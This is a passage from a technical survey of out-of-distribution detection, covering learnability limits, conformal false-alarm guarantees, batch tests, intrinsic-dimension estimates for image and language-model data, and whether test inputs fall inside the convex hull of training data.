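Zhang and colleagues argue that an input with zero density always ranks below a genuine one, because supports do not depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere, and they doubt that the supports of real data sets are disjoint. This reply seems weak for house numbers. Faint noise would give a house number a positive density, but in pixel coordinates that density would be tiny compared with a genuine photograph's, so a model that ranks the house number higher would still be wrong. The dependence on coordinates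 matters more for unusual inputs that the training distribution can produce, because their rank does depend on how the data are recorded.

### What a finite sample can teach

The results so far assume that the training distribution is known, but a real detector has only examples from it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether more examples must eventually lead to a good detector. The paper extends their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on genuine examples, approaches the lowest error that its family of classifiers allows as the number of examples grows. It must do so at a rate that holds for every pair of genuine and foreign distributions under consideration.

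If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions in a pair can overlap. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the best rule accepts an input of 0 if one input in a hundred is foreign and rejects it if half are. The training examples are the same in both cases, so adding more of them cannot show which rule is best. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC. It does not depend on the share of foreign inputs, but different foreign sources can require different rankings.

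Fang and colleagues showed that detection remains unlearnable even for disjoint supports if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that the problem persists with no restriction on the classifiers, even if the number of examples needed may differ from one distribution to another. The proof uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If the foreign source sends only that number, the rule that rejects it makes no errors, but a finite sample of the other numbers doesn't reveal which number to reject. If half of all inputs are foreign, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 25% for every pair of distributions with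 disjoint supports. The result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family has a finite VC dimension and some classifier in it makes no errors.

Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, though some of these help only in theory. If the supports are disjoint and there are finitely many possible inputs, an algorithm can memorise the training examples and reject everything else. It never accepts a foreign input, and with enough examples it will have seen nearly every genuine one. The result applies to digital images, which are finite in number, but there are 256^3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with 7,399 digits.

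Fang and colleagues also consider the case of finitely many possible training distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single classifier can come close to the lowest possible error both on genuine inputs and on inputs from every foreign source that might accompany them. This condition is plausible if the genuine inputs are photographs and the foreign ones are X-rays, but it fails if a foreign source can also produce ordinary photographs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

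Garov and Chaudhuri assume instead that genuine and foreign inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. Their detector draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts any input inside a ball. No foreign input can fall inside one, and the balls cover more of the genuine inputs as training examples are added. If the support of the genuine distribution also has a diameter below a known R, a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of genuine and foreign distributions that meets these conditions.

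The number of examples needed depends on the dimension, d. Suppose genuine inputs fill a ball of diameter R evenly, and τ is a quarter of R. A ball of radius τ around one example then covers at most a share 2^(−d) of the large ball. In ten dimensions, covering the large ball takes at least 1,024 examples. In 3,072 dimensions, the minimum is a number with 925 digits. But if the data lie on a flat ten-dimensional surface inside the larger space, the minimum is again 1,024.

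Garov and Chaudhuri can drop the gap τ if the supports are disjoint and one of the two densities is known to change gradually. If the foreign density is the gradual one, it must be low just outside the genuine support, where it is zero, so small balls around the training examples will contain few foreign inputs. This result still requires a known limit on how fast the density changes, as the first result requires a known τ. Neither number can be estimated from training examples for foreign inputs nobody has seen.

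### A guaranteed rate of false alarms

The rate of false alarms is easier to control, because it depends only on genuine inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score. Train the detector on part of the data, then score n genuine examples that it has not seen, the calibration set. As before, a low score suggests an OOD input. The conformal p-value of a new input is

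p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the new input is genuine and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Leave ties aside. The new score is then as likely to be the lowest as the second lowest, or to take any other place. If it is the k-th lowest, k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so p = k/(n + 1). The p-value therefore takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with equal probability, and for any limit t,

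P(p ≤ t) ≤ t.

With n = 999 and 12 calibration scores at or below the new one, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. A genuine input would get a value this low 1.3% of the time. A detector that rejects inputs with p ≤ 0.05 labels this input OOD and rejects 5% of genuine inputs. In general, a genuine input gets p ≤ t with probability at most t, and this bound is nearly exact. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower bound that falls short of t by less than 1/(n + 1).

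The derivation doesn't involve the dimension, the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. A detector that gives every input a random score satisfies the guarantee, and it will reject 5% of foreign inputs too. A bad score can do worse than a random one. If genuine numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and foreign ones 0.1, a detector that scores by density with t = 0.05 rejects numbers beyond about ±1.96, so it will almost never catch a foreign one. The probability that the input is genuine isn't 0.013 either, because it depends on how many foreign inputs there are and what they look like.

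The guarantee also fails if genuine inputs change after calibration, because the new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration inputs. The camera in the earlier example, which multiplied every coordinate by 1.05, causes such a change.

Another weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and a user has just one. With n = 999 and a limit of 5%, the actual false alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With n = 99, the standard deviation is 2.2 points, so a user could easily have a rate of 8%. Bates and colleagues construct more conservative p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but using them means detecting fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

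It may seem sensible to keep the threshold up to date by recalibrating on new, unlabelled inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this. Suppose a share π of new inputs is foreign, and their scores look exactly like the most unusual share α of genuine scores. The same mix of scores could arise with no foreign inputs at all, if genuine inputs had merely become more varied. To keep false alarms at α in that case, the detector may reject only a share α of all new inputs. It then catches at most a share

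α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the foreign inputs when there are some. For α = 5% and π = 10%, this is 34%, whereas the original threshold would have caught all of them. This is a worst case, and in the paper's simulations some milder kinds of contamination did less damage.

### Tests on batches

Weak evidence accumulates over a batch, as it did in the run of twenty numbers near zero. The earlier input with five abnormal coordinates out of 3,072 had a squared norm only 0.26 standard deviations above average. In a batch of m such inputs, the total excess grows as m but the random variation grows only as √m, so about 140 inputs are enough to reach three standard deviations.

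When the kind of difference is unknown, a two-sample test can compare the batch with a set of genuine examples. Stone (2026), in *PTED*, presents software for such a test, based on the energy distance. If X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ from the other, the squared energy distance is

D² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

The distance between the two distributions is zero only if they are the same. To decide whether the distance measured between two samples is unusually large, the program shuffles the labels that mark which sample each point came from, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times, counting how often the result is at least as large as the original. If the samples come from the same distribution, the original labelling is one of many equally likely ones, so the false-alarm guarantee is the same as for conformal p-values.

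For a batch of one, the test becomes a conformal p-value that scores each point by its total distance to all the others, with large totals counting as unusual. With 128 genuine examples, p is at least 1/129, however far away the input lies. More genuine examples lower this minimum, but the power to detect a given foreign source stays limited unless the batch grows too.

Fisher's method, a standard way to combine the p-values of single inputs, assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values aren't, because they share a calibration set. If that set contains unusually high scores, every new input looks worse. The correlation is tiny for any two inputs but adds up over many. Bates and colleagues calculate that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a nominal 5% rate of false alarms becomes 20.5%. They also give a correction.

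Testing inputs in batches does not help much when a foreign input is rare. Stone placed a single outlier in a sample of 100 points from a normal distribution, and none of the two-sample tests he tried rejected the sample, however extreme the outlier was. A test that is valid for every distribution has to allow for the possibility that the genuine distribution has a small distant cluster that the other sample happened to miss.

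Batch tests lose power in high dimension. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) examines close relatives of the energy distance, including the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples by the average similarity between their points. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on how much power the MMD loses as the dimension grows. Power fell little when the experiments shifted the mean of a normal distribution by 1 in every coordinate, which makes the total difference grow with the dimension, but it fell rapidly when they shifted only one coordinate.

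Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. This is the average evidence, measured as a log likelihood ratio, that one draw provides about which distribution it came from. Shifting one coordinate by 1 meets the condition, with a divergence of 0.5 in any dimension. For this shift, and with the usual choice of scale for measuring similarity, the squared MMD is approximately

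1 / (e(d + 2)).

At one kernel scale, the true value of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions, falls from 0.03 in ten dimensions to 0.0001 in 3,072. At other scales it can fall exponentially. As the true value shrinks, it becomes harder to distinguish from zero, even though the error in estimating it from a sample does not grow with the dimension. That property of the error had encouraged the belief that the test copes well with high dimensions. In simulations, the test's power fell with the dimension at every scale tested.

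These results come from calculations and simulations for particular distributions, and Reddi and colleagues leave a general proof to later work. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still describes the behaviour of such tests in high dimensions as "a pretty unexplored area". Someone who knew which coordinate had shifted could avoid the loss by testing that coordinate alone.

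If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, a small step off the surface can be just as hard to detect. Stone notes that such a step may produce an input that looks obviously wrong to a person, yet leave the distances between points almost unchanged. Suppose two genuine images are 10 units apart, and a disturbance moves one of them 1 unit at right angles to the line between them. The distance becomes √101, or about 10.05, an increase of 0.5%.

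A large batch can still reveal this if every input in it is affected. With 2,048 handwritten digits in each sample, Stone's test detected a small amount of random noise added to every image in one sample. A test that used only the direction in which the digits vary most missed the noise, because hardly any of it fell in that direction. Stone recommends measuring distances in a trained network's feature space (the activations in one of its inner layers), where each coordinate is more informative. But a network can discard the direction in which an input is abnormal, and then no test on its features can detect the abnormality.

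## Measurements of the intrinsic dimension of real data

The number of examples a detector needs can depend far more on the intrinsic dimension of the data than on the number of pixels, as it does for Garov and Chaudhuri's detector. Researchers can't observe the intrinsic dimension of a set of photographs directly, so they estimate it from the distances between examples.

### Estimates from neighbour distances

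If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that radius. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and on an m-dimensional surface it grows by a factor of 2^m, regardless of how many coordinates the data have.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into an estimator. Let T_j(x) be the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and suppose that the density is constant out to the k-th. A ball of radius T_j then takes up a share (T_j/T_k)^m of the volume of the ball of radius T_k. For a point that falls at random in the larger ball, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the average of log(T_k/T_j) equal to 1/m. The estimate at x is the inverse of the observed average:

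m̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

To get one figure for a whole data set, a common method averages 1/m̂(x) over all points and inverts the result.

With k = 2, only the ratio μ of the second-nearest to the nearest distance remains. For N points the estimate is

m̂ = N / Σ log μ_i.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. The density therefore has to be constant only over a very small region, but the estimator is more sensitive to noise at short distances than estimators that use more neighbours.

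Suppose six points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25, 1.40 and 1.70. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.140, 0.223, 0.336 and 0.531, which add up to 1.374, so the estimated dimension is 6/1.374 ≈ 4.4. With N points, the random error is roughly 1/√N of the estimate, or about 40% here and 1% with 10,000 points.

Ratios closer to 1 give a higher estimate. The second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, and about 0.1% farther in 1,000 dimensions. The estimators therefore calculate the dimension from the loss of contrast between distances that Beyer and colleagues described.

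### Photographs and generated images

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to popular image data sets, with several values of k.

| Data set | Coordinates | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
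| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

All of these estimates are tiny fractions of the number of coordinates. To check them, Pope and colleagues made realistic images of known dimension with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. If all but ten of the numbers stay at zero, the pictures have an intrinsic dimension of at most ten. For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates were around ten.

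The check went less well at higher dimensions. With 10,000 basenji pictures and 64 free numbers, the estimates ranged from 20 to 32, depending on k, and the range was the same with 128 free numbers. This isn't conclusive, because the generator may not make full use of the free numbers, so their count is only an upper limit on the pictures' intrinsic dimension.

In another experiment, Pope and colleagues set a lower limit on the dimension instead, by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. They confined the noise to a chosen number of dimensions, so the noisy data had at least that many. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, the estimates were between 136 and 197. With 256, they were between 20 and 28, hardly above those for the clean images. An estimate in the twenties is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds. Pope and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of examples,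 and add that the images' ordinary variation may have masked the noise.

TwoNN can greatly underestimate the dimension of standard normal data. With a thousand points and 3,072 independent coordinates, a typical point's nearest neighbour is 75.6 away, and its second nearest is on average about 0.25 farther. The mean of log μ is therefore about 0.0033, which gives an estimate of roughly 300. With 50,000 points, the estimate is about 370. The formula assumes constant density within the neighbourhood, but here the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the rest of the data. For a fixed number of points, the estimate grows only as the square root of the dimension once the dimension is large. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, also find that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension.

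The estimate also depends on the estimator. Pope and colleagues applied four methods to CIFAR-10 and got 7, 11, 21 and 96. TwoNN gave 15 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-100, although handwritten digits surely vary in fewer ways than photographs of a hundred kinds of object. Pope and colleagues preferred the Levina–Bickel estimates because the other three methods failed to recover the dimension of the basenji pictures generated from ten numbers. That is a sensible reason, but it tests the method only at a dimension where its bias is small. The safest conclusion is that image data have far fewer dimensions than pixels, but the actual number is quite uncertain.

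### One surface or several

A single smooth, connected surface has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimension. A handwritten 1 takes fewer numbers to describe than an 8, and if a 2 gradually changes into an 8, the images in between are neither digit.

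Brown and colleagues tested whether the classes are separate using generators that turn random noise into images. A generator is a continuous function and its noise comes from one connected region, so it can't produce two separate groups of images without also producing images along some path between them. If the classes are separate, training one generator per class should therefore work better than training a single generator for all of them. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same amount of computation and measured how much the generated images differed from real ones with a score called FID. Separate generators lowered the FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the images at random instead of by class made the FID worse on both datasets, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement. On SVHN the difference was within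 the error. On CIFAR-100 separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class.

This evidence is indirect, because one class may be easier for a generator to learn than ten even if a few odd images connect the classes. The evidence that classes differ in intrinsic dimension is more direct. Estimates for individual classes varied widely within every data set except SVHN, by more than random subsampling could explain.

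An average over a whole data set can hide differences in dimension between its parts. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with an estimated dimension of 22, and another 64,000 with an estimated dimension of 3. The estimate for the two sets together was 5. The method averages inverses, and the inverse of the mean of 1/22 and 1/3 is 5.3, so the combined estimate is much closer to the lower one. If a detector uses a single distance threshold, genuine inputs from the higher-dimensional parts will cause more of the false alarms, because examples there tend to lie farther apart.

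### Formal tests

An estimator returns a number even if the data do not lie near a surface. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, gave an algorithm that tests whether such a surface exists. The user chooses its dimension m, a maximum volume V, an allowed mean squared distance ε between the data and the surface, and a minimum reach τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface, so it is small where the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. Without the limits on volume and reach, any finite dataset would pass the test, because a sufficiently contorted curve can pass through any finite set of points.

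With high probability, the algorithm correctly reports either that a surface exists within somewhat looser limits or that none exists within somewhat stricter ones. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the ambient dimension, but it grows at least as fast as V/τ^m, which is ten billion times V for m = 10 and τ = 0.1. The number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with the number of examples. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that Fefferman and colleagues don't give the values of key constants, which makes the test unusable in practice.

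*Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (Tamai, 2026) restricts the search to surfaces defined by polynomial equations and gives an explicit procedure that also returns a candidate surface. With the other settings fixed, the number of examples it needs grows at most as n^(q+1), where n is the ambient dimension and q is the highest degree of the polynomials. For quadratic equations and 3,072 coordinates, n^(q+1) is about 29 billion. These papers show that the manifold hypothesis is testable in principle, but they provide no evidence about whether photographs satisfy it.

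### Inside language models

Robinson and colleagues built a test that takes less computation and applied it to language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. The test counts how many other embeddings lie within a distance r of a given one. On a smooth m-dimensional surface, the logarithm of the count rises linearly with the logarithm of r, with slope m. A significant change of slope within the reach is evidence that the embeddings don't lie on such a surface.

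After a correction for the number of tokens tested, the test rejected a smooth surface around 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B. These are only about 0.1% of the tokens, but a single genuine exception refutes the claim that the whole set lies on one smooth surface. Around the other tokens, the test only failed to find evidence against the claim. However, Robinson and colleagues had to estimate the reach by inspecting plots, so the tokens could still lie on a very sharply curved smooth surface.

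The estimated dimensions also varied widely. At small distances, a quarter of the tokens in Mistral-7B had a dimension of 9 or less and another quarter had 220 or more. The median was 48 at small distances and 6 at larger ones, so the intrinsic dimension of these embeddings depends on the scale of the measurement.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found a similar dependence in the inner layers. They collected a model's internal states at the last word of many text passages. Prepositions had a higher dimension than nouns when the comparison used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word. Nouns had seemed to have the higher dimension in the initial sample, which contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions.

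States for the same word tend to cluster. If a word occurs 400 times, most of the 128 nearest neighbours of one of its states belong to the same word, so the estimate reflects how that word varies with context, whereas the neighbours of a word that occurs four times nearly all belong to other words, so the estimate reflects the vocabulary. Osman and colleagues predicted that with 10,000 states and k neighbours, the shift from measuring one word to measuring the vocabulary begins at 10,000/k different words, and results from eight models matched this prediction.

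Schulte and Rügamer make a more basic objection. Most network layers are Lipschitz functions, meaning that they can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and such functions can't increase the dimension of a set. Yet estimates usually rise through a network's early layers. This rise can't reflect the true dimension, so the bias must vary between layers, which makes even comparisons between them unreliable. In the language models they studied, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two neighbours at distances of 10 and 11 move to 20 and 21, the ratio of their distances falls from 1.10 to 1.05 and the estimate roughly doubles. They also note that a vocabulary is a finite set of points, so its dimension is zero.

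The mathematical point is correct in the limit of ever smaller distances. But apparent dimension can depend on scale. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional up close but looks like a three-dimensional ball from across the room. A detector has a limited number of examples and has to work at the distances between them, so a dimension estimated at that scale can be useful even if it isn't the true one.

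Other recent papers report low, stable values. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the internal states of three model families have 15 to 22 dimensions, out of 768 to 2,048, and low curvature. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds 20 to 25 dimensions for the paths that states follow during reasoning, whatever the subject or model size. This agreement is weaker evidence of low dimension than it seems, because estimates were similar for noisy CIFAR-10 images that have at least 256 dimensions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that small neighbourhoods lie near smooth surfaces even if the whole doesn't, citing the results of Robinson and colleagues.

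### How well the examples cover the surface

Suppose N examples lie evenly in an m-dimensional ball of radius R. A new input near the centre has on average N·(r/R)^m examples within a distance r. This number reaches one at

r = R · N^(−1/m),

which is roughly the gap between the input and its nearest example. The table uses N = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Intrinsic dimension m | Gap, as a share of R | Examples needed for a gap of R/2 |
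|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 1,024 |
| 26 | 0.66 | 67 million |
| 256 | 0.96 | about 10^77 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | about 10^301 |

If genuine inputs never come from some part of the surface, a distance-based detector can flag an input there as foreign only if that part is wider than the usual gap between an input and its nearest example. With m = 10, large empty parts can be detected this way. With m = 1,000, the nearest example is almost as far away as the edge of the ball, and more data will not help.

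Coverage is therefore feasible at ten dimensions but poor at 26, the highest Levina–Bickel estimate for CIFAR-10. If the true dimension is in the hundreds, which the experiments with noise do not rule out, 50,000 images cover almost nothing. Real images cluster, so typical gaps are smaller than these, but clustering does little to reduce the gaps around rare kinds of image.

Pope and colleagues tested how intrinsic dimension affects learning by training classifiers to tell generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles. As the number of free inputs to the generator rose from 16 to 128, the classifiers needed more examples to reach the same error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels on a side made little difference. This supports the idea that the dimension of the surface the images lie on matters more than the number of pixels, at least for classification.

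### Directions off the surface

If CIFAR-10 images lie on a 26-dimensional surface, then at each image 3,046 of the 3,072 independent directions lead off the surface, where the training data provide no information about how the model should behave.

For example, suppose a linear model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and x₃ is zero in every training example. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₃ keeps its random starting value. The model can be perfect on inputs where x₃ is zero, but setting x₃ to 5 shifts its output by five times that random value. A penalty on large weights would shrink w₃, but because of the training method rather than anything in the data.

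With 3,046 such weights of typical size s, a step of length 1 off the surface changes the output by about s in a random direction and by about √3,046 · s, or 55 times as much, in the worst direction. Networks are not linear, so these numbers are only an illustration, but the training data likewise do not constrain a network's output in directions they do not cover.

Stone noted that small steps of this kind hardly change the distance to the nearest example. When m = 10 and the gap is 0.34R, a step of 0.1R at right angles to the surface increases the distance by only 4%, while the gap varies by about 13% from one genuine input to the next.

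von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, use the local dimension itself as a signal. Seen from a point outside a cluster, many of the cluster's members are at similar distances, which makes the estimated dimension high. Their score multiplies the estimate at the input by the average inverse of the estimates at its neighbours. If the input has an estimate of 12 and all its neighbours have 3, the score is 4, whereas an ordinary point scores about 1. In a three-dimensional example with lines, planes and scattered noise, most noise points had much higher estimates than the points on the lines and planes. (Others combine local dimension with a model's likelihood, as Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) note in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*)

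A detector could also fit a flat patch to the nearest examples and measure the input's distance from it. Fitting a ten-dimensional patch takes at least eleven examples, and they must be close enough together that the surface between them is nearly flat. When even the nearest example is a third of the radius away, the surface may not be flat enough.

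## Counts of test inputs inside the convex hull of the training data

The convex hull fills the gaps between training examples without requiring an estimate of the surface they lie on or its dimension. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) proposed calling a prediction an interpolation if the input lies in the convex hull of the training data, and an extrapolation if it lies outside. Many researchers believe that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. If that is true under these definitions, the hull marks the region where a model can be trusted.

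### Checking membership

An input z lies in the hull of the examples x₁, …, x_n if it is a weighted average of them:

z = Σ yᵢxᵢ, with Σ yᵢ = 1 and every yᵢ ≥ 0.

These conditions are linear in the weights, so a linear program can either find suitable weights or show that none exist. This takes far less computation than constructing the hull, which is impractical in high dimensions.

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The input (1, 1) is inside their convex hull because it is a weighted average of them, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The input (3, 3) is outside because the only weights that produce it and add up to one are −1/2, 3/4 and 3/4, and the first is negative.

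An input is outside the hull exactly when a flat boundary separates it from all the training examples, meaning that some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for any training example. In the example, the sum of the two coordinates is 6 for the input (3, 3) and at most 4 for the training data. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checks whether an input is in the hull by looking for such a boundary.

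An input lies outside the convex hull of the training data if some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training example. Few new inputs from the training distribution meet this condition in two dimensions, but nearly all do in thousands of dimensions, because there are so many possible weighted sums. For example, suppose 50,000 training examples and a new input all have 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates. If the weights are the new input's own coordinates, scaled to length 1, the weighted sum is about 55 for the new input. For each training example it is a standard normal number, and the largest of 50,000 such numbers is usually a little over 4.

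### Counts on images

Yousefzadeh found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of its training set. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 from the hull, while two training images are 4,838 apart on average. Shuffling the pixels of all the images put the test images much farther from the hull, so the real test images are related to the training images despite lying outside it. The real test images were also outside the hull in the 64-dimensional feature space of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

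In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training data. They varied the number of coordinates from 1 to 147 by cropping each image to its centre or shrinking the whole image. The share fell roughly exponentially as the number of coordinates increased.

They then tested the feature space of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 512 features in the relevant layer. They selected 10, 20 or 30 features at random from a network trained on ImageNet and from one with random weights. For comparison, they computed features as random weighted sums of the pixels. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

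| Features | Test images | 10 selected | 20 selected | 30 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Trained network | CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Trained network | ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Untrained network | MNIST | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| Untrained network | CIFAR | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| Untrained network | ImageNet | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random sums | MNIST | 83% | 12% | 0% |
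| Random sums | CIFAR | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| Random sums | ImageNet | 81% | 48% | 22% |

The share of test images inside the hull depends mostly on the number of features. Adding features can move images out of the hull but not into it, because a weighted average of training images that matches a test image in 30 features also matches it in any 10 of them. The shares with all 512 features would therefore be no higher than with 30. Training the network made little difference except on MNIST.

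Balestriero and colleagues conclude that in more than about a hundred dimensions, models practically always extrapolate. Since many of these models are accurate, an input's being outside the hull can't be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

### The flat subspace that contains the data

Balestriero and colleagues showed with artificial data that low intrinsic dimension, which images have, does not necessarily make new inputs likely to fall inside the hull. When the data had d independent normal coordinates, the number of examples needed to keep a fixed share of new inputs inside the hull grew exponentially with d. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding ambient dimensions did not change this number. When the data lay along a curve that bends through all d dimensions, the number again grew with d, although the curve's intrinsic dimension is one.

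They conclude that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. For example, the photographs of the teapot on the turntable lie along a curve, but this curve probably bends through a great many dimensions of pixel space.

Whether new points fall inside the hull depends on the shape of the data as well as the dimension of the flat subspace containing it. A disc and a circle both lie in a plane. If a thousand examples are spread evenly over a disc, about 97% of new points from the disc fall inside their hull. On a circle, no new point does, however many examples there are, because all the examples lie on one side of the tangent at the new point.

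Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls reaching an input outside the hull extrapolation if the input still lies in the flat subspace spanned by the training data, and hyperpolation if it does not. For example, if a border pixel is black in every training image of a digit, an image in which that pixel is white requires hyperpolation. The linear program can check whether an input lies in the subspace if it allows negative weights.

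Leaving the subspace is a much better warning sign than leaving the hull, because genuine inputs rarely leave the subspace. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Among 60,001 images of this size, at most 785 can lie outside the smallest flat subspace containing the other 60,000, so a new genuine image has at most a 1.3% chance of lying outside the training images' subspace. But many foreign images will also lie in the subspace, and all of them will if the training data span the whole of pixel space.

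### How many examples would be enough

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly in a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, and almost surely outside if there are fewer. The claim about fewer examples is correct, but the claim about more examples is not.

What Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, studied was whether all n random points are corners of their hull, which means that each lies outside the hull of the others. For any fixed ε > 0, they proved that as d grows, the probability of this tends to

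- 1 if n = 2^(d/2) · d^(−ε),
- 0 if n = 2^(d/2) · d^(3/4 + ε).

Below the first number, a new point is almost surely outside the hull of the examples, because it and the examples are all corners of their combined hull. Above the second number, at least one point almost surely lies inside the hull of the others, but only a tiny share of the points may do so. For d = 100, 2^(d/2) is about 10^15.

It takes vastly more examples for new points to fall inside regularly. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that with

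n = (d/2x)^(d/2)

examples, the share of the ball inside the hull tends to e^(−x). For a share of one half, x is 0.69, which gives about 10^93 examples for d = 100. Even then, about half of the training examples are still corners. The error in the cited theorem therefore made interpolation look far easier than it is, and correcting it strengthens the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues.

The number depends heavily on the distribution. Suppose each coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so that the examples are random corners of a cube. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid found the threshold for this case, and Giannopoulos (2023), in *Threshold for the measure of random polytopes*, explains the proof. The share of the cube's volume inside the hull tends to 0 if the number of examples grows at a lower exponential rate than

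(2/√e)^d ≈ 1.213^d,

and to 1 if it grows at a higher one. For d = 100 this is about 240 million, a tiny number compared with 10^93.

However, when genuine inputs are corners of a cube, the hull's volume is a misleading measure of how many new ones it will contain. No corner is a weighted average of other corners, so a new genuine input lies outside the hull unless it repeats a training example. With 10^15 examples in 100 dimensions, the hull contains nearly all of the cube's volume, but the probability of a repeat is below 10^(−15). A detector that accepts inputs inside the hull will therefore reject nearly all genuine inputs and accept nearly all foreign inputs spread evenly through the cube.

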